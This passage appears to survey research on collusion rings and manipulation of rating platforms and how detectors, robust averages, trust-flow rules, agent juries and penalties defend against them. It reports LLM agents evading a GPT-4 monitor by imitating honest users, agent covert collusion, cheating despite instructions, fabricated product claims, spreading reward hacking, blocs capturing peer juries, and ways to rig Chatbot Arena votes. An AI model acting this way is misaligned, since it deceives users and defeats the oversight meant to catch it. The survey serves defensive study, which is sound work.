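Requiring a login raises the price of an account, a limit on votes lowers *m*, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, raises the price of an action. Refusing to count votes on previously used questions would cost the attacker more, about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to learn to recognise the models' answers to each new question. In the simulation, moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 votes but 24,000 interactions, because the attacker abstained when its model was absent. At $2.20 each, those interactions would cost about $53,000. A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this expense by hiding a recognisable mark in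 the model's answers.

Not all of these defences would suit a platform for agents. A CAPTCHA that stopped bots would stop the honest raters as well.

Huang and colleagues also tried the likelihood test, flagging voters whose records had less than a 1% chance of coming from an ordinary voter. It caught attackers who voted at random when their model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered ratings, so that attackers who copy the ratings also copy the errors and become easier to identify. Larger alterations improve detection but make the published ranking less accurate.

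By January 2025, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a system for identifying malicious users, and its developers were adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA. The developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues think a wealthy attacker would be almost impossible to stop, because the attacker could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate.

### Attacks on graph neural networks

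Attackers can also mislead detectors that learn from the rating graph. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) built an attack program called MonTi for a setting where a group of fraudsters cannot change its existing records but can add new ones, such as fake reviews or accounts. MonTi chooses the attributes and links of the new nodes so that a graph neural network classifies the group's old nodes as honest.

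In the more realistic test, MonTi had no access to the detector it attacked and was trained against a simpler network instead. The table shows the share of the groups' fraudulent nodes that three specialised detectors missed before and after the attack.

| Detector | Yelp reviews | News articles | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 29.8% → 55.6% | 48.0% → 88.4% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 59.1% → 94.2% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
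| GAGA | 28.0% → 29.6% | 21.7% → 41.3% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The share of fraudulent reviews that GAGA missed barely changed except when MonTi practised on GAGA itself, which raised it to 37.7%. Keeping a detector's design secret may therefore offer some protection. But CARE-GNN missed a smaller share, 31.9%, when MonTi practised on a network of the same type than when it practised on a different one.

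Larger groups escaped detection more often. On the news data, the attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48% to 59% for the smallest groups and from 55% to 99% for the largest. Larger groups could also add more nodes, up to a limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Attackers could do much of the damage with little skill. When the researchers gave the new nodes the attributes of randomly chosen real ones, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fraudulent news articles, compared with 89% under the full attack. New neighbours can change how a graph neural network classifies a node, whereas a ring's FRAUDAR score doesn't depend on its members' links to outsiders.

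Choi and colleagues did not retrain the detectors after the attack, though a platform could. In the earlier *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a detector against an opponent from the start. They treated spam detection as a contest and looked for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Such training prepares a detector for the strategies included in the contest, but agents built on language models may find others.

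### Agents that see their partners banned

The attackers in these studies were programs that followed a fixed method. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead gave LLM agents a goal and let them work out how to respond to a platform's countermeasures. The simulations covered a social network and an online market, each with 1,000 agents, 100 of them malicious. The malicious agents had instructions to spread misinformation or promote fraudulent sellers, and they shared notes on what had worked.

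In one condition, GPT-4 periodically examined a group of agents, and the platform banned any that GPT-4 flagged. After seeing their partners banned, the surviving malicious agents began to imitate ordinary users. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth, and its hit rate also fell.

These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because one agent in ten was malicious and a detector that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of the time. If GPT-4 never flagged an honest agent, an accuracy of 94.7% would mean that it caught 47% of the malicious ones, and 91.3% would mean only 13%. But an accuracy of 91.3% could also come from catching 80% of malicious agents and wrongly flagging about 7% of honest ones. A platform would need both rates to know whether the detector was still useful.

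In another condition, the platform put a warning on every malicious post, starting halfway through the simulation. Misinformation then spread more slowly and the fraudulent sellers' profits stopped rising. The malicious agents responded by writing many more new posts and choosing their words more carefully. This was a best case for the platform, since the researchers knew which agents were malicious and labelled their posts without error.

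Groups without a leader did more harm than groups that followed a leader's orders. Preventing agents from reflecting on their results, or from reading their partners' reflections, reduced both the harm they did and their ability to adapt. When the researchers sorted the reflections by content, those of malicious agents tended to cluster. Sharing lessons may therefore leave evidence, but a platform would need access to the agents' private notes to use it.

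The agents saw the bans but did not know how the detector worked. They also had an explicit common goal, so the study is better evidence of how deliberate groups adapt than of how agents adapt when they gradually come to favour one another.

### Is detection futile?

Results like these suggest a more general argument against trying to detect rings at all:

1. Sufficiently capable agents can imitate honest raters perfectly.
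2. A detector can find a ring only if the ring differs in some way from honest raters.
3. A ring of sufficiently capable agents is therefore invisible.

A ring that votes exactly as honest raters would can't be detected from its votes, but it also gives its members only the scores that honest raters would give them. Suppose honest raters would upvote half of B's posts. If agent A upvotes the same half, B gains nothing from being in a ring with A. If A upvotes 60% of B's posts, B gains, but A's record now differs from an honest one, and a detector could use that difference.

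This reply works only if "exactly" covers everything that affects the score. A could upvote only the posts that deserve it, but always within the first minute, when an upvote does most to make a post visible. A's vote count would look honest, and a platform that kept no timestamps would miss the suspicious timing.

The argument is still right that a ring can hide a gain that is small compared with the ordinary variation in honest votes, and that it can exploit a platform's uncertainty about what honest raters would do. At the Agents4Science conference, honest AI reviewers' average scores differed by nearly two points, so a reviewer who gave a partner's paper a generous 4 would not have stood out.

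The Chatbot Arena attacker had not reached this limit. It kept more than 85% of its gain after evading the likelihood test, so its votes still differed from honest ones, and a better test might have detected the difference.

### How much a ring can hide

Relative entropy measures how easy it is to tell two patterns of behaviour apart. The cryptographer Christian Cachin used it to define how well a secret message is hidden in ordinary-looking text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to agents from different organisations. Detection in this setting is "black-box" because a monitor can see messages, actions and timing but cannot look inside other organisations' models.

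For votes, suppose an honest rater upvotes with probability *p* and a ring member with probability *q*. The relative entropy per vote is

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.52, it is about 0.0008. Over *n* independent votes, the relative entropy adds up to *nD*, and every possible test obeys

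hit rate − false-positive rate ≤ √(*nD*/2).

For the proof, a test can be described by the list of voting records it flags. Its hit rate is the probability that a ring produces a record on the list, and its false-positive rate is the probability that honest raters do. The difference between these rates is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference any list could achieve. This distance is at most √(*nD*/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

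Suppose a ring wants to give its members 50 more upvotes than they would get from honest voting, and honest raters upvote half of what they see. The ring can spread the extra upvotes over few or many votes on its members' work. The last column of the table shows how often a test that counts upvotes would catch the ring at a false-positive rate of 5%. In this case, no other test can catch the ring more often at the same false-positive rate.

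| Votes on members' work | Ring's upvote rate | Upper bound on hit rate minus false-positive rate | Hit rate of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 52% | about 1 | 64% |
| 25,000 | 50.2% | 0.32 | 16% |
| 250,000 | 50.02% | 0.10 | 7% |

The bound in the first row is uninformative because the two rates can never differ by more than 1. In the last row, even the best test does little better than flagging 5% of groups at random.

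For small differences like these, the bound is roughly *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of extra upvotes. To double its hidden gain at the same risk, the ring must cast four times as many votes, which is harder if votes carry a fee or a daily limit. The gain also becomes less useful as votes increase. With 250,000 votes, the members receive 125,050 upvotes instead of 125,000, which would hardly change an average score.

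The ring could concentrate its extra upvotes on a few posts where they matter more, but this would make them easier to detect. If honest raters would cast 50 upvotes in 100 votes on those posts and the ring casts 100, the chance that honest raters would do the same is less than one in 10³⁰. Voting honestly on outsiders' work would not help a ring the platform already suspects, because the platform can leave those votes out of the test. It would help a ring that nobody suspects yet, because the platform would have to search many groups and set a stricter threshold to avoid accusing honest ones.

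The calculation assumes that votes are independent, which is often false for language models that share errors or follow the visible score. When votes are dependent, the relative entropy of the whole voting record replaces *nD*. Dependence can make collusion easier or harder to detect. Ring members that upvote at the normal rate but always choose the same posts give the detector extra evidence, but honest raters that copy one another make suspicious runs of votes more common.

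It also assumes that the platform knows how often honest raters upvote. If that rate could be anywhere from 48% to 52%, an observed rate of 52% is not suspicious, however many votes the platform collects.

Finally, the bound applies only when a platform observes ratings without intervening. A platform can also run experiments, such as hiding one agent's upvotes from another or showing an agent the same text under two author names. A ring may differ much more from honest raters in the data from these experiments.

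### When screening helps although colluders respond

*A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) provides rare field evidence of what colluders do when they learn how a detector works. It studies Japanese construction firms in government auctions that rank bids by price and quality combined. When two competing firms almost tie, either could easily have won, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. Among the firms that failed this test, narrow losers bid about 2% more than narrow winners.

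The researchers identified 240 suspicious firms with this and a related test. In February 2019 they sent letters to 107 of them, chosen at random in groups of firms that often bid together. Each letter explained the method and showed the firm its own results. Afterwards, the price gap in the first test fell from 2.0% to 0.3% among firms that received a letter, but only from 1.9% to 1.4% among the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The related test showed no significant change.

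Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, the most the government would pay, so the firms did not appear to have started competing. Instead, losing firms more often bid above the reserve price, where they could not win. This removed their bids from the near-ties that the test examined, but bidding to lose is also a well-known sign of bid-rigging. A platform that runs several tests may therefore catch a ring that has adapted to only one.

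*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether tests still help if colluders know about them in advance. Some tests can make collusion easier. Two firms that sell the same product cannot sustain a cartel if δ, the weight they give to the next round, is below 0.5. But if a regulator fines firms after any sudden change in the winning bid, the firms can charge the highest price and treat any undercutting as the start of a price war. The price war would bring a fine, so neither firm dares to undercut, and the threat of the fine sustains a cartel that would otherwise fail.

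A rating platform could make the same mistake. In the earlier upvoting example, an agent with δ = 0.1 prefers to defect, because defection is worth 5 and loyalty 4.4. If the platform penalises any account whose voting changes abruptly, and the penalty takes 10 from the defector's payoff in the next round, defection is worth only 4 and the agent stays in the ring.

Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe tests", which an honest party will almost certainly pass once there is enough data, whatever everyone else does. A cartel member can therefore leave, behave honestly and avoid the penalty for failing, so the cartel cannot use the test to keep members loyal. They prove that, with enough data, safe tests create no significant new opportunities to collude and cost honest firms almost nothing.

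By this standard, Bajari and Ye's test for conditional independence is safe under their assumptions, but their test for exchangeability may not be. An honest firm bidding against a cartel may fail the exchangeability test because it bids differently from the cartel's members, and the cartel could deliberately make a defector fail it. The independence test would also be unsafe for AI raters, because honest copies of one model make the same mistakes. A platform can still use an unsafe test to choose whom to examine, as long as it penalises only those who also fail a safe one.

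Besides avoiding harm, safe tests can break up cartels. In one of Ortner and colleagues' examples, the most profitable plan for two firms is to bid the maximum price every time, and the regulator flags firms whose bids are too often almost equal. To pass, the firms must sometimes lower the winning bid. This makes staying in the cartel less valuable, so each firm is more tempted to undercut the other. The cartel collapses if the discount factor δ is only slightly above the level needed for collusion.

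The upvoting example works similarly. Suppose a detector limits two agents so that they can safely exchange favours in only one round in four, on average. A loyal agent then expects to gain a quarter as much from future rounds, which raises the threshold for δ from 0.2 to 0.5. Agents with δ = 0.4 would stop exchanging favours altogether, while those with δ = 0.6 would continue but gain only a quarter as much.

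Colluders that survive such a test have adapted to pass it, so a test can reduce collusion while rarely flagging anyone. A platform should therefore judge a detector by whether scores become more accurate, as well as by how many rings it catches.

Ortner and colleagues also offer evidence that cartels adapt without receiving a letter. In about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, almost no losing bids were close to the winning one. A cartel trying to avoid tests for nearly equal bids would produce this gap, but would then fail the test for missing bids. The evidence is only suggestive, because a cartel that coordinates its bids through a go-between could produce the same gap.

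### What each detector costs a ring

A detector that a ring can evade is still useful if the ring must give up most of its gain to evade it. Methods differ widely in how much they make a ring give up, and in the evidence from colluders that adapt.

| Detector | What a ring must give up to avoid it | Evidence with adapting colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on votes or bids | Some favours, or the effort of many honest votes | Min and colleagues' attacker lost under 15% of its gain; Kawai and Nakabayashi's firms changed their bids |
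| Density searches such as FRAUDAR | Links between members | Planted accounts with camouflage |
| Graph neural networks | The cost of adding accounts or reviews | Choi and colleagues' attack greatly increased misses on two of three datasets |
| Timing | Fast, coordinated votes | None in the studies described here |
| An LLM that judges behaviour | Obvious promotion of partners | Ren and colleagues' agents became harder to detect |
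| Monitors that read messages | Open planning | Some agents had orders to stay covert |
| Probes of internal activity | Unknown | None in the studies described here |

Density searches put one of the clearest limits on a ring, because members who want to evade them must favour one another less or spread their favours over more accounts. Evading timing detectors hurts a ring most where early votes decide which posts people see. A tacitly colluding ring can avoid a monitor that reads messages without giving anything up, since its members have no plan to discuss.

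None of these studies tested a detector against LLM agents that knew how it worked. The attackers that knew this were either firms run by people or programs written by researchers, and Ren and colleagues' agents knew only that bans were happening. Ghanem proposes a suitable test, in which agents that know the detector's design revise their methods over several rounds while researchers record how quickly detection gets worse. That paper contains only placeholder results.

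A version for ratings should also measure how far the ring's scores exceed honest ones in each round. If detection gets worse only because the agents have stopped favouring one another, the detector has still served its purpose.

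## Limiting a ring's influence and penalising its members

A platform that finds a possible ring can give the suspects' votes less weight, stop them from rating one another, investigate them or expel them. It usually isn't sure that they are colluding, so the choice depends largely on what each response does to suspects who turn out to be innocent.

| Response | Harm if the suspects are innocent | How a real ring can respond |
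|---|---|---|
| Discount their votes | Their opinions count for less, and sellers they liked lose part of their score | Add more accounts |
| Block mutual rating | Agents that know each other's work best cannot rate it | Trade favours in a circle, so that A rates B, B rates C and C rates A |
| Investigate | Delay, and some loss of privacy | Behave honestly until the investigation ends |
| Expel | They lose their income and the reputation they have built up | Return under new names |

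Suppose that acting against a real colluder prevents harm *B*, and acting against an innocent agent causes harm *H*. If a flag is right with probability *p*, acting does more good than harm on average when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If expelling an innocent seller does nine times as much harm as expelling a colluder prevents, the platform should be more than 90% sure before it expels anyone. If discounting an innocent agent's votes does only a quarter as much harm as discounting a colluder's votes prevents, being 20% sure is enough. A flag from a detector with 15% precision would justify neither, but it could justify an investigation if the platform can handle six or seven cases for every colluder it finds.

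Another advantage of discounting is that a platform can adjust it to how sure it is of collusion. Suppose a seller has 20 honest ratings that average 80, and 20 suspects each add a score of 100, which raises the mean to 90. If the platform thinks each suspect is equally likely to be honest or colluding, it could count each of their scores as half a rating, and the mean would be 86.7. If it is 90% sure they are colluding, it could count each score as a tenth of a rating, and the mean would be 81.8.

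### Averages that resist a minority

A platform can also limit a ring's influence without identifying its members, for example by publishing the median (the middle score when all scores are in order) instead of the mean. Suppose the seller's 20 honest ratings consist of four at 80 and two at each other whole number from 76 to 84.

| Added scores of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
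| 5 | 84 | 81 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 82 |
| 19 | 89.7 | 84 |
| 20 | 90 | 92 |
| 21 | 90.2 | 100 |

The median rating stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as the ring supplies fewer than half of the total. Once the ring supplies half, it gains more from the median than it would from the mean.

New sellers are the most exposed, because when a seller has only three scores, two friendly or hostile ones decide the median. *AgentValve* reports that a single top score, costing less than six cents in fees, was enough to lift the typical rated agent on the ERC-8004 registries above 90. The median also hides bad service to a minority. A seller that satisfies 60% of its customers and cheats the other 40% could have a median of 100.

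### Caps, receipts, sealed votes and random raters

A cap per operator counts all of an operator's ratings as one. If one operator gave all 20 of the added scores, the seller's mean would rise only from 80 to 81. If 20 independent operators gave one each, the cap would change nothing, so it works against Sybil accounts but not against tacit collusion. The platform also has to know who owns each account. An established company can easily prove its identity, but the requirement may put off a hobbyist with one agent.

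A platform can also accept ratings only from agents that have paid for the work. This excludes raters who never tried the service, but an operator with two accounts can still have one pay the other and lose only the transaction fee. If the platform took a 5% commission, faking a $10 sale would cost another 50 cents, but honest sellers would pay the same commission on real sales. Requiring payment would also prevent new sellers from getting ratings for free samples they offer to attract customers.

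Hiding votes until everyone has voted prevents herding. Each voter first submits a code computed from its vote and a secret random number. When voting closes, the voter reveals both, and anyone can check that they match the code. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* points out that herding agents do not judge independently. Tokenfeed's *AI agents get a constitution before they need one* summarises a simulation in which hidden votes raised the precision of a group's decisions by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points compared with combining reputation weighting and discussion.

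Sealed voting is less effective against a ring, because its members do not need to see one another's votes in advance. Once the votes are public, one member can still punish another for a missing upvote. Keeping votes secret permanently would weaken that threat, but it would also prevent outside researchers from searching them for rings. Sealed voting also delays a newcomer's first visible score.

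Assigning raters at random makes it hard for ring members to rate each other's work. If a platform with 1,000 agents picks three random raters for each item, an item by a member of a ten-agent ring has only a 2.7% chance of getting at least one rater from the ring. Random assignment helps most honest newcomers, who get raters without needing connections, but those who do unusual work may get raters who don't understand it. It suits conferences better than marketplaces, where buyers choose their own sellers and a platform would have to pay for independent tests.

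### Why treating every account alike fails

The median fails if an attacker can create enough accounts to outnumber honest raters. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that an attacker can manipulate any rule that treats all accounts alike by creating extra accounts. Traupman writes in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that a reputation system is open to Sybil attack if relabelling the accounts leaves the reputations unchanged.

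Suppose an attacker copies the entire rating graph, creating a Sybil account for every real account and a matching link for every real link. A rule that treats all accounts alike must give each copy the same score as its original. The copy of the most trusted account therefore ties for first place, although no honest party has dealt with it.

A rule can avoid this problem by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer who wants to know whom to trust. The attacker can copy the buyer's account, but the rule still measures trust from the real one. In maximum-flow rules, for example, each link's capacity is the amount of trust one party places in another, and a seller's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer.

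In an example with four parties, A is the buyer and D is the seller. A trusts B up to 5 and C up to 3, B trusts D up to 4, and C trusts D up to 6. B can pass on only 4 of the 5 units of trust it receives, while C can pass on all 3, so D's score is 4 + 3 = 7.

Now suppose C and D belong to one attacker, who raises C's trust in D from 6 to 1,000. If D's score were the sum of the trust placed in it, it would rise from 10 to 1,004. The maximum flow stays at 7, because all trust that reaches the attacker has to cross either the link from A to C, which carries 3, or the link from B to D, which carries 4. Adding a thousand Sybil accounts between C and D would not raise it either. The attacker can raise its score only by persuading A or B to trust it more.

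*AgentValve* uses the same limit to control payments. A payment goes ahead only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity, which AgentValve then reserves until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees the capacity, while negative feedback removes it permanently. In the example, honest agents could never have more than 7 units at risk with the attacker at one time. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts.

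This protection costs about $0.04 to $0.21 for a common payment, so it makes little sense for a typical x402 payment of one cent. A new provider must also pay a fee for its first link from one of the trusted accounts the network is founded on.

A ring that captured those founding accounts could control everyone's scores. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes several separate sets of starting accounts, with members chosen by lot for limited terms. Some seats would go to members regardless of reputation, so that dominant members do not keep choosing others like themselves. The trust measure would be the median across the sets, so a ring that captured fewer than half of them could not push it outside the range given by the others. The paper presents these rules as proposals that still need testing.

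Measuring trust from a starting point is not enough to make a rule safe. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

### What it costs to manipulate Anduin

Ramji and colleagues built a maximum-flow rating, Anduin, from their record of 66 million agent payments. It assumes a buyer trusts the sellers it already pays. Trust flows from the buyer to those sellers, then to other buyers who pay them, and then to new sellers those buyers pay. Each link's capacity depends on the amount paid.

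Suppose one buyer paid $4 to a data seller. A second buyer paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and a third buyer paid $1 to each. The maximum flow from the first buyer to the new seller is 4, because all of it has to pass through the first buyer's $4 link. This plain version often gives several sellers the same score. The version that performed best multiplies the $4 by the number of other buyers who connect the two sellers, here two, for a score of 8.

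An attacker can create fake buyers, but those buyers must pay the real buyer's existing sellers to get onto any path. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who pays *m* dollars to sellers outside its control cannot raise its own seller's score above *m*, however many accounts it creates.

The ratings were tested on 813 buyers who soon afterwards paid an established seller for the first time. The table compares Anduin with a popularity ranking and with collaborative filtering, which counts the new seller's buyers who also share a seller with the customer.

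| Rating rule | Buyers whose actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering but cost about 23 times as much to manipulate. To take first place for all 813 buyers, an attacker would have to spend 20% of the $41,331 those buyers had spent. Ranking sellers by popularity looks even safer for first place, because an attacker would have to outdo the busiest seller in the market, but popularity is a poor guide to what buyers want.

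The protection is weaker against an attacker with a narrower aim. Under Anduin, a top-25 place costs only 1.3% of the buyers' spending, and first place for the largest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291. The test also covers a small part of the market, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers paid anyone in the 30 days after the ratings were calculated.

The guarantee counts money paid to honest sellers as a cost of the attack, but in tacit collusion, independent agents that already buy from popular sellers for their own work would have those links at no extra cost. They would still have to pay one another, though that money would not be wasted if each bought services it could use.

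Honest newcomers face a delay. A buyer with no payment history sees no ratings, so it may have to start from a list of approved sellers. A buyer with a history sees no rating for a new seller until another buyer, connected to it through a shared seller, has tried the new one.

### Juries of agents

A platform with thousands of agents may want the agents themselves to decide investigations. Google DeepMind tested this idea in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

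When the agents had mechanisms to review and sanction one another, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. No honest agent was sanctioned in those tests. Without these mechanisms, 44–50% of all proofs were fraudulent.

An earlier DeepMind experiment helps explain the difference. Its agents were told not to cheat, but those that objected to cheating had no tools to stop it (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 24% of the agents reported the cheating, while 5% started cheating after first refusing. One agent decided that the threat of detection "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences.

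Under the new system, however, a dishonest bloc of about half the agents could take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. If a platform draws five jurors at random, a bloc of 10% of the agents would have a majority on about 1% of juries, a bloc of 30% on 16%, and a bloc of 50% on half. Juries of fifteen would cut the figure for the 30% bloc to 5% but would not help against a bloc of half. Expelling honest agents also increases the bloc's share of the remaining agents. Once 50 dishonest agents have expelled ten of 50 honest ones, they would have a majority on about 60% of five-member juries.

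Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better. When a jury comes from outside the group, a bloc does not gain seats on it by adding accounts to the group. Anthropic used a similar division of labour when 45 agents searched software for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decisions.

A separate authority may itself be dishonest. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town whose agents belonged to three organisations, one of which kept the central record of crimes. When that organisation cheated, its system let 71 of its own agents' crimes through, upheld none of 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no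 false convictions in ten runs.

A jury on a rating platform would also have a harder job than one in the DeepMind study, because no program can confirm that two agents are trading favours, whereas software can check a Lean proof. Jurors that run on the same model may also share errors, so five matching verdicts could provide little more evidence than one.

### Whether penalties deter agents

Expelling a colluder removes its votes, but a milder penalty works only if the agent changes its behaviour. Sanctioned agents in the simulated town did not change theirs. Agents there could steal, burn down buildings, and intimidate or punch each other, and in some conditions others could report these crimes and have the offender sanctioned. In the main test of reporting, the median time between a sanction and the agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported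 them.

This is narrow evidence about agents in general, because all the agents ran on Grok models and one agent, whose prompt had encouraged it to offend, committed 86–100% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Better proof may have restrained the other agents. Victims' reports held up 92% of the time when a shared record could confirm them and 42% of the time when they relied on witnesses, and crime was lower with the record in four of five paired runs. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in five.

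Prevention was far more reliable. When the software rejected crimes before they took effect, it blocked 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. On a rating platform, the closest equivalent is to block mutual ratings instead of punishing agents for them afterwards. Hyland-Wood and two colleagues helped design the software they tested, but they registered their plans in advance and reported every run.

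Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied penalties in a market where LLM agents write product listings. Even with an instruction to be honest, agents under competitive pressure invented product features in 63–80% of listings. The platform could not check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation by

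penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is its complaint rate, and *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinise their claims less and complain less often about each lie.

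With *c* = 0.5, a seller with a 6% complaint rate loses nothing. At 15%, a seller with a reputation of 0.2 loses about 0.06, and one with a reputation of 0.8 loses about 0.15. A ring could exploit such a rule by filing false complaints until an honest rival exceeds the allowance.

The penalty protected buyers even when sellers kept lying, because sellers with low reputations sold less. The sellers themselves became more honest only when the researchers added a short note each time a seller's reputation fell, telling the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Agents then invented far fewer features, but they still did so freely when lying carried no penalty. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt was not enough to produce the same self-correcting reasoning. Agents may therefore need help to connect a penalty with its cause, and an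 operator that profits from the lies has no reason to provide that help.

The timing of a sanction also matters. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a warning from an honest agent worked if it came before the system accepted a cheat, but largely failed if it came afterwards. Other agents were less likely to copy the cheat when a single line told them that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejecting the cheat protected only partly, since many agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat in the shared record. A rating platform might do better to hold back suspicious votes until it has checked them, so that other agents never see them succeed.

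### Penalising the agent or its operator

An operator can replace a penalised agent with a copy, so penalising the agent may achieve nothing. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes an experiment in which two new malicious robots arrived whenever the group removed a robot. At one stage, the removals caused a sharp rise in the number of malicious members.

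*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking each agent to a legal person who is responsible for its conduct. Once someone has verified a breach, everyone who deals with the agent would restrict what it may do, in proportion to the breach, until the operator puts things right. The paper treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later behaviour. Holding operators responsible does not depend on the answer, because it relies on people and companies wanting to avoid losses.

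Those losses have to outweigh the gain from colluding. If a ring earns an operator $20 and the platform catches one ring in four, the operator must stand to lose more than $80. A refundable deposit could put that much at risk even if the platform did not know the operator's legal identity. However, every honest newcomer would have to deposit $80 before earning anything, and if the platform wrongly flagged 5% of them, they would lose an average of $4 each.

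Penalising the operator of a Sybil ring is easy to justify, because that operator controls every account. An operator whose agent has drifted into tacit collusion may not know about it, so the platform could first send the operator its evidence and impose a penalty only if the favours continue. That gives the operator a chance to change the agent's instructions, switch to another model, or delete the agent's notes on who has upvoted it.
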